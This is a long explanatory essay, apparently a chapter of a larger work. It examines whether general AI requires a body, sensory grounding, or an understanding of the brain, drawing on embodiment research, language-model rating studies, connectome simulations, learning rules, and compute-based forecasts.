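Dreyfus's argument about rules doesn't apply to deep learning, since nobody writes the rules a network follows. In the 1992 edition of his book, he extended his case to neural networks, arguing that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs and had a similar body. Language models count against this because they can often pick out what matters in a contract or a bug report, although they may have learned to do so from text written by people who have bodies and needs.

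In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters, never to the things they stand for.

Harnad's solution was to connect a basic set of symbols to the world through the senses and build the rest from those. A child who has learned to recognise horses and stripes can recognise a zebra at first sight after being told that it is a horse with stripes. So even on Harnad's account, people can learn many concepts from description. That leaves open how large the basic set has to be, and whether a camera is enough to ground it.

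*Language writ large* holds that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, and suggests that some of their apparent understanding comes from constraints built into language. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* treats the role of grounding in human meaning as an open question, and describes a test that compares a model trained only on text with a grounded one. If the two show no measurable differences, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for the concepts tested.

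Concepts can be grounded in the environment as well as in the body. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* distinguishes features of a person's body, such as being left-handed, from regularities in the environment, such as the downward pull of gravity. Both can shape what a concept means to someone.

Brooks came to a similar interest in bodies through engineering. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that researchers should build complete robots that act in the real world, starting with very simple ones. One of his robots had three layers of control. The lowest kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander, and the top one sent it towards distant places. Each layer linked sensing to movement. The robot had no central map of the room and did not need one, because it could look again.

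This supports the claim that a body helps, because a robot that can check its surroundings has less to remember and calculate. Hillel Chiel, a biologist who also contributed to the workshop report, gives another example: robots with built-in reflexes can cross rough ground without working out their responses in advance.

Brooks also argued that reasoning should be fairly simple once a system can sense and act, because evolution took billions of years to produce animals that move and sense well, while human reasoning appeared very recently. He may be right about the order in which evolution worked, but engineers have not had to follow it, since language models can write and reason without first learning to move through the physical world.

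The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) and later books that people understand abstract things through bodily ones. People say that prices rise, a student grasps an argument and a friend is warm. These metaphors follow patterns. For example, "high turnout" and "falling demand" both describe more as up, perhaps because people see the level rise when they pour more water into a glass. Bakshi draws on this work to argue that general intelligence requires grounding.

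Bodily experience may well explain how such metaphors began, but people can learn to use them without it. Many English speakers say they have "run out of steam" though they have never worked a steam engine. A language model can likewise learn from text to say that prices "rise". Lakoff and Johnson could reply that using a metaphor correctly is not the same as understanding it, but someone would then have to find a test that shows the difference.

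### What language models know about smell and movement

One possible test is to ask models how people experience words. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two large earlier surveys. Seven questions were about qualities not directly tied to the senses or movement, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine. Six asked how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, such as smell or touch. Five asked about actions with a particular part of the body, such as the foot or the mouth.

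The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini. They then measured whether people and models put the words in the same order, using the rank correlation

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. Suppose people rank four words by how much they involve the feet as "kick", "walk", "chair", "justice", and a model swaps "walk" and "chair". Two of the differences are 1 in size and the others are 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

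GPT-4 scored 0.93 for how good or bad a word's meaning is, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand or arm. But it scored only 0.64 for how exciting a word is, which has no direct connection with the senses. People disagree with each other about what is exciting, so the researchers also compared individual people with one another and with each model:

| Kind of question | Comparisons | No sign that the model agreed with people less than people agree with each other |
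|---|---|---|
| Not directly about senses or movement | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six of the successes on the senses and movement.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the same words are similar for models as for people. For example, "pasta" should be closer to "noodles" than to "roses", even though all three have a smell. OpenAI's models did only slightly worse on the senses than on non-sensory questions, but much worse on movement. Google's models were about equally weak on the senses and movement. The finding that movement is hardest therefore depends partly on the model.

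Training on images seems to have helped. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images and text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that the correlation for vision was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. For actions with the foot or leg, it was 0.38 and 0.58. In general, GPT-4 improved most on the questions whose answers are closely related to vision in human ratings. This relationship explained about 70% of the variation in improvement between questions for OpenAI's models, but only 26% for Google's. The newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways that the companies have not disclosed, so training on images may not explain all of the improvement.

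Touch was one of the areas that improved, although neither model can feel anything. A picture gives a good idea of how sandpaper feels. The psychologists Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out in their commentary *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* that people also combine sources, learning some concepts by tasting or grasping things and others from language alone.

The experiment supports the claim that text is a poor source of knowledge about movement, but it is weaker evidence that such knowledge needs a body. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about their movements, which would also help explain why the web is of so little use for training robots. The models at first refused to rate their own experience because they have no bodies, so the researchers asked what people experience. The test therefore measures how well a model predicts human experience,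 not whether it has such experience. It also used models from 2023.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, found that a language model can close much of the gap without a body. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 English words. Its agreement with people about which words have similar links to the senses and movement rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.58 on the English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet that version also improved on movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

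The model still depended on bodies, because the people who supplied the ratings had them. But a system that can learn from people's bodily experience doesn't need a body of its own. However, what the model learned depended heavily on the form of the training. When Wu and colleagues trained it on questions and answers instead of people's ratings, its own ratings of words hardly improved.

A larger gap appears when models have to choose what to mention. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. The models gave more word associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states. For "justice", a model might offer "law" and "equality", while a person might recall feeling angry at an unfair referee. The best model's correlation with people was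 about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. In a second experiment with different words, these figures were 0.33 and 0.91.

The models did much better when the researchers asked them directly to rate words for colour, emotion, movement and 11 other qualities. The best correlation with human ratings was 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between people. Larger models did better at rating but not reliably better at listing. Chlapanis and colleagues also looked inside Google's Gemma models and found internal features that tracked social and sensorimotor content. Strengthening such a feature made the model mention more properties of that kind.

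The models therefore have much of this knowledge but do not use it as people do. This may be because they have no feelings to recall, or because developers train them to give helpful, general answers, which would favour "law" over a story about a referee. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference might matter for writing a novel, but there is no obvious reason it would prevent a model from doing a company's accounts.

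### People with missing senses or little movement

Studying people who lack a particular kind of bodily experience is a more direct way to check whether understanding depends on it. People can experience colour only by sight, yet Xu and colleagues cite several studies in which people born with little or no sight understood colour concepts much as sighted people do.

In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues studied blind people's knowledge of colour in more detail. Blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow, but both groups expected two bananas to have the same colour more often than two cars, and gave similar reasons. The blind participants could also reason about objects they had never heard of, so they had learned more than a list of facts. People can learn to reason about colour without sight, but they need sight to know what yellow looks like.

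People born without hands provide a similar test for movement. Some psychologists have proposed that we understand another person's action by imitating it in the parts of our brain that control movement. If so, someone who has never had hands should find hand movements hard to understand. In 2016 Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported eight experiments with people born with missing or very short arms. These participants could recognise, predict and remember hand actions as well as other people did, with some variation between individuals.

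Intelligence seems to need little movement. Without treatment, children with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited muscle disease, can usually sit but never walk, and their intelligence is typically normal. Hirotada Ototake, who was born without arms or legs, graduated from Waseda University in Tokyo and became a well-known writer. These cases count against the idea that a child has to crawl, walk or handle objects in the usual way to learn to think.

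Paralysis in adults tests a different claim, that thinking requires movement, because these adults had already learned to think with a working body. The psychologist John Watson proposed that thinking consists largely of tiny movements of the muscles used for speech. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith let his colleagues paralyse him completely with a form of curare, a muscle-relaxing drug, while they kept him breathing. He stayed conscious throughout and could later describe what they had said and done. Decades later the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby, whom a stroke had left almost completely paralysed, composed a book in his head and dictated it by blinking one eye.

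Smith's experiment is strong evidence against Watson's version of the claim, even though it involved only one person. It does not rule out a weaker version, in which bodily activity is part of some thinking. For example, many people can multiply large numbers on paper but not in their heads.

All of these people have bodies. Someone born blind can hear, touch and move. A child who cannot walk can still look around, cry when hungry, feel pain and smile at a parent who smiles back. Smith's muscles were paralysed, but he could still feel his skin, and his heart was beating. They all also have brains that evolved to run a body.

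Even taken together, these cases also don't show that a mind could develop without any senses or any way of acting. People can manage without sight, without hands or without walking, but a mind may still need some source of experience, even if it doesn't need any particular one. Similarly, a four-engined aircraft can keep flying after losing any one engine, but that doesn't mean it can fly with none. No human case can show what happens when every source of experience is missing, so the evidence on that question has to come from machines.

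### Two opposed papers from 2026

Fellous and colleagues argue that general intelligence does need a body. Their reasoning has three premises:

1. The only agents that everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies.
2. Intelligence, in a broad sense, is adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing world, and many animals show it.
3. The complex behaviour of animals such as octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with the more advanced behaviour of people.
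4. So, as a hypothesis, a generally intelligent agent needs a body, though a body may not be enough.

Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, makes the same inference from known cases in a separate statement in the report.

This inference is weak because all the agreed cases of intelligence share many other features. They are made of cells, need food and descend from a common ancestor. The same reasoning would imply that a generally intelligent agent needs cells. Bakshi accepts that human intelligence is the only example of general intelligence available for study, but warns against treating a single example as a definition. Further evidence or argument is needed to show which human features general intelligence requires.

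Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the problem clearer:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if a body is needed) / P(evidence if it is not).

The fact that every intelligence produced by evolution has a body does not change the odds that intelligence needs one. Natural selection works only on living things, all of which have bodies, so the probability that every evolved intelligence has a body is 1 whether or not intelligence needs one. Evidence that could change the odds would have to come from something that evolution did not make.

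The second premise adds little support because it defines intelligence partly as the ability to survive and reproduce. An organism needs a body to do either, so the definition assumes much of what the argument is meant to show. The word "agreed" has a similar effect. Some people consider language models intelligent, but the premise excludes them because others disagree, sometimes on the grounds that the models have no bodies.

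Fellous and colleagues have better reasons than this inference. They argue that an agent that explores its surroundings learns how they respond, and gets rewards and punishments that mean something to it. This is how a body could help, and it would support the stronger claim that intelligence needs a body if nothing else could provide the same benefits.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that something else can. Their case runs as follows:

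1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience.
2. Prediction needs no grounding. The other three do, because the agent needs something outside its own symbols to show which outcomes are better and what its actions cause.
3. A digital environment with consistent rules can provide this grounding.
4. So intelligence does not need a body.
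5. Intelligence does need grounding.

One thought experiment describes a language model that has to earn money online. It writes and sells small programs, keeps notes, compares what each product earns and puts more effort into what works. A human helper transfers money and gets past bot checks, but all the ideas come from the model. Sales figures show whether its plans succeed, so its symbols are tied to something outside them.

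They also answer the objection that real motivation comes from the need to stay alive. They argue that survival is a hard goal in a complicated environment, and that a sufficiently hard goal in a complicated digital environment could provide the same motivation.

Ma and Narayanan's argument that intelligence needs grounding has a gap. They argue that the four properties are enough for intelligence, but this does not show that intelligence requires them. Similarly, a car needs fuel to get someone to the station, but the person might also be able to walk. To fill the gap, they add that prediction alone would not satisfy any of the five published definitions of intelligence they examined. That helps only if every intelligent system must have at least one of the other three properties.

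The conclusion about bodies doesn't have this gap, since a single intelligent agent without a body would prove it. But the definition of intelligence it relies on is too broad. A program that learns Go by playing against itself has a goal, predicts, finds out which moves lead to wins and improves with experience. It seems to have all four properties in the definition, but it cannot book a train ticket. Ma and Narayanan's argument may show that a bodiless system can be intelligent in some sense, but general intelligence also requires breadth. The evidence for breadth comes from what language models can do, including their scores on reasoning tests, rather than from the definition.

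The two papers also disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they define embodiment differently. For Ma and Narayanan, it means being present in physical space. Fellous and colleagues include simulated systems, provided that they act on their own, sense and change their surroundings, and keep an identity over time. Applied to four examples, the definitions give roughly these results:

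| System | Fellous and colleagues | Ma and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|
| Language model answering one question | No body | No body |
| Language model earning money online | Unclear | Grounded, but no body |
| Simulated robot in a simulated kitchen | Has a body | Grounded, but no physical body |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Has a body | Grounded, with a body |

If a simulated body counts, general AI could need a body without needing robot hardware. Slow progress on robot hands and touch sensors would then not delay it.

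Fellous and colleagues also suggest that having a body may distinguish actual general intelligence from the simulated kind that language models may already show. This makes their hypothesis hard to test, because a system without a body could do everything a person does at a computer and still count as a simulation. It would meet the computer-only definition, though, because that definition depends only on the work done.

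Ma and Narayanan accept that learning how physical things behave would be extremely inefficient without a body, and that a body may be the only practical way to do it. They reply that intelligence doesn't require this knowledge. But many desk jobs do, so the concession matters for forecasts. Someone who designs kitchens, for example, has to know that a drawer will hit an open dishwasher door. If systems could learn enough of this only through bodies, computer-only general AI might have to wait for robots.

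They also expect AI to arise first in systems with bodies, because it is hard to build a simulated world that is complex and consistent enough. But the systems closest to computer-only general AI in late 2026 are language models that learned mainly from text and images, and robot makers now build robot control policies on top of such models.

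## What is not known about the brain, and whether builders of AI need to know it

Even if general AI can do without a body, it might still have to wait until neuroscientists find out how the brain works. "How the brain works" covers four kinds of knowledge:

- Wiring: which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another.
- Activity: which neurons fire, and when.
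- Learning rules: how experience changes the connections.
- Computations: what the circuits work out from their inputs, such as how hard to grip a wet glass.

Research on the brain's wiring has advanced fastest. Researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

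### From 302 neurons to 86 billion

The first complete connectome, published in 1986, was of *C. elegans*, a worm one millimetre long. It took 15 years and combined slices from several worms. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe how far researchers have come since then:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Activity recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
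| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete, in several individuals | About half the neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 in the brain | Whole brain photographed, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain, roughly once a second |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Most of the brain, but not neuron by neuron |
| Mouse | About 70 million in the brain | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Up to a million neurons near the surface |
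| Human | About 86 billion in the brain | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples from patients |

The mouse sample comes from MICrONS, a project that published its main results in 2025. Its researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a living mouse, then mapped about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses in the same tissue. Few other datasets show both the wiring and the activity of the same animal's brain. But by January 2025, people had checked the output fibres of only about 1,700 of the neurons.

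Mapping the brain's wiring is getting cheaper. It cost about $16,500 per neuron in the original worm project and costs about $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, whose low end is the same: $7 billion to $21 billion for corrections alone. Mapping a human brain at $100 per neuron would cost $8.6 trillion, so it depends on much better software. The newest tracing programs already make far fewer errors.

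Recording brain activity is harder than mapping the brain because the animal has to be alive. Researchers usually record many neurons at once by making them glow when they fire, but this method typically captures only 1 to 30 images a second, while some fly neurons can fire more than 200 times a second. Brain tissue also scatters light, which hides individual neurons deeper than about 1.5 millimetres in a mouse brain. Nobody has yet recorded over 90% of any animal's neurons individually at the same time. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete maps of mammal brains to become possible long before complete recordings do.

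### What wiring can predict

A complete map can predict a surprising amount. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly connectome into a working model of more than 127,000 neurons. Each model neuron has a voltage that rises or falls with its inputs and leaks away over time, and the neuron fires when the voltage passes a threshold. When one neuron fires, its effect on another is

effect = s × n × w,

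where n is the number of synapses between them, s is +1 if the first neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them, and w is a strength that is the same for every synapse in the brain. The researchers adjusted only w. They chose a value at which stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made a feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

The model's predictions agreed with 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly about feeding and grooming. This is strong evidence that wiring matters, because the model has only one adjustable number and so could not easily have been tuned to match the results. But feeding and grooming are fairly automatic responses. The model leaves out learning, hunger and the brain's activity at rest, so it cannot explain why a fly that has just eaten ignores sugar.

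Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used deep learning to model part of the fly's visual system. They fixed the model's connections to match the fly's wiring and trained the unknown properties of its neurons until the model could detect motion in film clips. Many model neurons then responded to moving edges much as real ones do, although the researchers had not trained them to match recordings of real neurons. When the researchers disrupted the wiring, the match got much worse.

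Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the head of the worm C. elegans one at a time and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the connectome, the map of the worm's wiring, did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that spread beyond their synapses. Almost 40 years after the first such map, one of the most complete models of the worm, BAAIWorm, covers 136 of its 302 neurons and reproduces little more than zigzag crawling towards food.

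### The fly in the computer

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. The company's chief executive called it "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026).

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's model. Software then reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and uses them to steer the simulated body. Engineers chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects turning or speed. The simulated fly's visual neurons have little influence on what it does, and it cannot learn.

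For walking, the brain model set only the direction and speed. Separate controllers, which engineers had trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. In real flies the rhythm of walking seems to come from the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies*, in The Transmitter, reports that even headless flies can walk. Eon's model had no nerve cord, but later models could include one, because *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps a fly's brain and nerve cord together.

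Bing Brunton, the biologist who argues that intelligence needs a body, responded with a deliberately absurd experiment. In *The digital sphinx*, her team connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and used reinforcement learning to train a network that turned the worm's neural activity into leg movements. The simulated fly walked, even though worms have no legs. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus thinks even a random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, who helped write the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, told the magazine it was fair to say that Eon's fly was not a full copy.

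Reviewers for the journal eLife pointed out that Brunton's team had not tried a random network in place of the worm's. This matters because a worm's nervous system produces rhythms for crawling, which training may have adapted for walking. Still, the experiment shows that realistic walking is poor evidence of a realistic brain. It does not undermine Shiu's earlier results on feeding and grooming, because those predictions came directly from the brain model, without a trained network in between.

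Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal steps that lead to them. They give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. By this standard Eon's fly is at most a partial emulation, because its walking comes from a different source than a real fly's.

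### Why a complete map is not an explanation

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a 1970s computer chip that engineers already understood. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, traced its wiring and built a simulation of its 3,510 transistors. While the simulation ran three video games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*, the researchers recorded every transistor, giving them more complete data than any neuroscientist has for a brain.

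Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from the chip and checked which games still started, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing certain transistors stopped only *Donkey Kong* from starting. Those transistors did simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that the other games happened not to need at that point. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from the results that they were the chip's *Donkey Kong* transistors.

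The researchers also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, as the activity of some neurons in the visual system does. These transistors had no special role in producing the picture. The methods found real patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip reads an instruction, carries it out and stores the result.

A chip is an imperfect stand-in for a brain. Many brain regions specialise in particular tasks, and neurologists have learned a lot about language, memory and vision by studying injuries. The experiment therefore shows that these methods can fail even with perfect data, but not that they always fail.

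It also shows that people can copy a machine without understanding it. The simulated chip ran *Donkey Kong* correctly even for someone who had no idea how the chip worked. An accurate emulation of a brain might likewise think without anyone being able to explain how. But people could copy the chip because a transistor is a simple switch whose behaviour engineers know.

A biological neuron is much more complicated than a unit in an artificial network. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one neuron. They used a detailed computer model of a neuron from a rat's cortex, including the branches that receive its inputs. They gave the model random inputs and trained networks to predict, to the millisecond, when it would fire. Accurate predictions required a network of five to eight layers. When the researchers removed NMDA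 receptors from the model, which help nearby inputs on a branch to reinforce one another, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

The size of the network needed to imitate a neuron depends on the type of network, so imitating one with a deep network doesn't show that every neuron computes as much as a deep network. The original network had millions of weights, but in 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues imitated the same model neuron with fewer than 10,000 by using units with better memory. No one knows how much of a neuron's complexity matters for thinking, which is one reason estimates of the brain's computing power vary so widely.

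A model can match a circuit's behaviour without working in the same way. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of part of the stomatogastric ganglion, the stomach circuit of crabs and lobsters. Each version had different connection strengths and neuron properties, yet more than 400,000 produced a normal rhythm. Larger models have the same problem, including the Blue Brain Project's simulation of 4.2 million neurons in a rat's cortex. The project had no map of the real connections, so it placed simulated ones mainly where fibres came close together. The model's circuits could have been wrong even where its activity resembled a rat's.

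### How the brain learns from its mistakes

Neuroscientists know far less about the brain's learning rules than about its wiring. When a dart lands too low, the thrower's brain has to solve the credit assignment problem, working out which of its trillions of connections to change and in which direction.

Deep learning solves it with backpropagation. Suppose an input x passes through two connections with weights w₁ and w₂, so the output is w₂ × w₁ × x. If the right answer is t and the error is the square of the miss, then

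slope for w₁ = 2 × (output − t) × w₂ × x.

With x = 1, w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3 and t = 5, the output is 6 and the slope is 2 × 1 × 3 × 1 = 6, so w₁ should go down. The formula for this slope includes w₂, the strength of a connection further along. A computer can look up w₂, but a synapse has no obvious way to do so, because signals normally travel along a neuron's output fibre in only one direction.

Other neurons could carry the error backwards, but their connections would have to match the forward ones in strength and keep matching them as the brain learned. Each neuron would also need a record of what it had been doing when the mistake happened, and a way to tell error signals from ordinary ones. These are the main reasons neuroscientists doubt that the brain uses backpropagation in its standard form.

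Experiments have found simpler rules that use information available at the synapse. For example, a connection often gets stronger if the first neuron fires just before the second, and weaker if the order is reversed. This rule could help an animal learn that one event predicts another, but it does not depend on whether the dart hit the board. The chemical dopamine can add some of this information, because its level changes when a result is better or worse than expected. But the same dopamine reaches a huge number of synapses without singling out the ones responsible, so learning from it takes many attempts.

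The brain may use an approximation of backpropagation. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues trained small artificial networks by sending errors back through fixed, random connections that did not match the forward ones. The networks still learned, because their forward weights gradually adjusted to suit the random ones. But in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that this method did much worse than backpropagation on a large image-recognition test. In other proposals, separate branches of a neuron receive the errors. No experiment has established which method the brain uses.

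Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to make backpropagation popular, suggested in 2023 that it might be a better learning method than the brain's, because a language model can store far more facts than a person does with far fewer connections. But people learn language from a tiny fraction of the text used to train a language model. Engineers would benefit most from a method that combined both strengths, and nobody knows whether one exists.

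### "We cannot build what we do not understand"

The argument that general AI has to wait for neuroscience runs as follows:

1. Nobody understands how the brain produces intelligence.
2. Engineers cannot build what nobody understands.
3. So engineers cannot build general AI until neuroscientists understand the brain.

The first premise is true, at least for human intelligence. The second is a problem because it is unclear whether engineers have to understand the brain, intelligence in general or the machine they are building.

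Aircraft are the usual counterexample. The Wright brothers watched birds change the shape of their wings to steer, and built an aircraft with wings that twisted. They needed to know how air acts on a wing, so they tested up to 200 small wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel, but they did not need to know how feathers grow or how a bird's brain controls its muscles. Their success shows that engineers who understand flight can build a flying machine without understanding birds.

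Language models are a better counterexample because their developers had no complete theory of language or reasoning. They knew how to train a network, but they still cannot explain most of what the trained weights do. Neuroscience made some early contributions. The first artificial neurons, in 1943, were simplified versions of real ones, and the design of image-recognition networks drew partly on studies of the visual cortex in cats. But neither contribution depended on knowing how the brain handles language.

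Supporters of the argument can reply that language models still lack what the brain does best, which is to learn quickly and control a body at little cost. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so in 20 years it uses about

0.02 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 20 ≈ 3,500 kilowatt-hours.

In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, a 2020 language model, had used about 1.3 million kilowatt-hours, or some 370 times as much. Fellous and colleagues attribute part of the difference to hardware. Brain cells calculate through their physical behaviour, while a digital computer has to simulate a network with long sequences of arithmetic. They also point out that people store new memories during sleep with little damage to old ones, which engineers have not reproduced well.

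The reply gives engineers a good reason to study the brain but does not show that they must. High energy use makes a system expensive rather than impossible, and millions of people can share the cost of one trained model. Robots have also learned to fold laundry with methods that draw little on neuroscience. The argument is most persuasive for lifelong learning, because today's leading models still rely on fixed weights and the brain is the best working example of an alternative. Engineers might still find a different solution to that problem.

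### NeuroAI and the embodied Turing test

NeuroAI is the attempt to improve AI using what neuroscientists learn about brains. In 2023 Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and more than 20 colleagues, including LeCun and Kording, set out a programme for it. Using evolutionary reasoning like Moravec's, they argued that AI should first match the abilities people share with other animals, such as moving through unfamiliar places, adapting to change and using little energy.

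They proposed an "embodied Turing test" to measure progress. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the new version, a judge compares an artificial animal with a real one. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam as a real beaver does. Researchers could start with simpler animals and simulated bodies.

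The beaver test is a useful addition to benchmarks that measure only language and reasoning. A machine that could build a dam from whatever branches it found would have much of the physical skill that household robots lack. But passing the test would not show whether neuroscience had helped. Brunton's worm-controlled fly looked right for the wrong reasons, and a robotics company might pass the test using only teleoperation data and reinforcement learning. To show the value of NeuroAI, researchers would have to compare two otherwise similar systems and find that the one with a design taken from the brain learned faster or used less energy.

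NeuroAI also matters more for all-work general AI, which would benefit directly from better ways to control movement. Computer-only general AI would benefit mainly if the same research made learning cheaper or faster.

### Whether the brain's learning algorithm is simple

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks engineers could learn what they need from the brain without understanding most of it. In his forum post *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he distinguishes the brain's learning algorithm from what it produces. A developer can write the program that trains a language model without being able to explain the trained weights. Similarly, an engineer who knew how the cortex learns could run that algorithm on new data without understanding the resulting connections.

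In later work Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The first, which includes the cortex and cerebellum, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and, in his view, learns almost everything from scratch during a person's life. The second, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contains inborn reflexes and drives such as hunger. He expects the learning algorithm to be simple enough for people to discover and write as software. He thinks an AI would need some drives to guide its learning, but not a full human set.

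Experiments on ferrets give this some support. Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the brain that normally processes sound. Neurons there came to respond to lines at particular angles, and the animals could use this area to see. Parts of the visual cortex also become active when blind people read Braille. Both findings suggest that different areas of the cortex learn in much the same way.

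However, the areas differ in their layers and types of cell, and the ferrets' rerouted vision was less sharp than normal. Byrnes also points to the small size of the genome, which limits how complicated the algorithm can be. But this limit is loose, because even 1% of the genome's 750 megabytes would be enough for about 150,000 lines of computer code at 50 characters a line. Researchers have looked for decades for the brain's answer to the credit assignment problem, which is presumably part of the algorithm.

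Byrnes warns that engineers could build a very capable system before they know how to give it anything like the inborn drives that make people care about one another. He thinks those drives may be harder to work out than the learning algorithm.

The timing of Byrnes's route is also harder to predict than that of emulation. Scientists expect human brain emulation is probably a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. Researchers can track progress towards it by counting the neurons they have mapped and the cost of each one. There is no similar measure for an undiscovered algorithm, so Byrnes's route could be much quicker than emulation or take longer.

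## Estimating the date of general AI from the brain's computing power

Some forecasters try to predict when general AI will arrive without waiting for an explanation of how the brain works. They estimate how much computing the brain does, then work out when machines will be able to do as much. Computing power has grown fairly steadily for decades, so it is easier to project than the discovery of an algorithm. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP per second measures a computer's speed, and total FLOP measures the size of a job, such as training a network.

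### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec made one of the best-known early forecasts of this kind. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because scientists understood its work well enough to compare it with computer vision programs. In a 1998 article he estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives

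10⁶ × 10 × 100 × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Ten years earlier, in *Mind Children*, Moravec had estimated 10¹³ operations per second. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed in about 2010, and human-level AI to arrive around the same time. Supercomputers reached it early, with Japan's Earth Simulator running at more than 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second by 2002, but human-level AI did not follow.

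Moravec's forecast is not very sensitive to errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power, because the computing power of machines grows exponentially. If it doubles every year, a tenfold error in the estimate moves the date by only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 years. But exponential growth does not protect the forecast if general AI needs more than fast enough hardware.

### Carlsmith's estimate for the whole brain

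Joe Carlsmith, a researcher with a background in philosophy, revisited the question for Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the answer.

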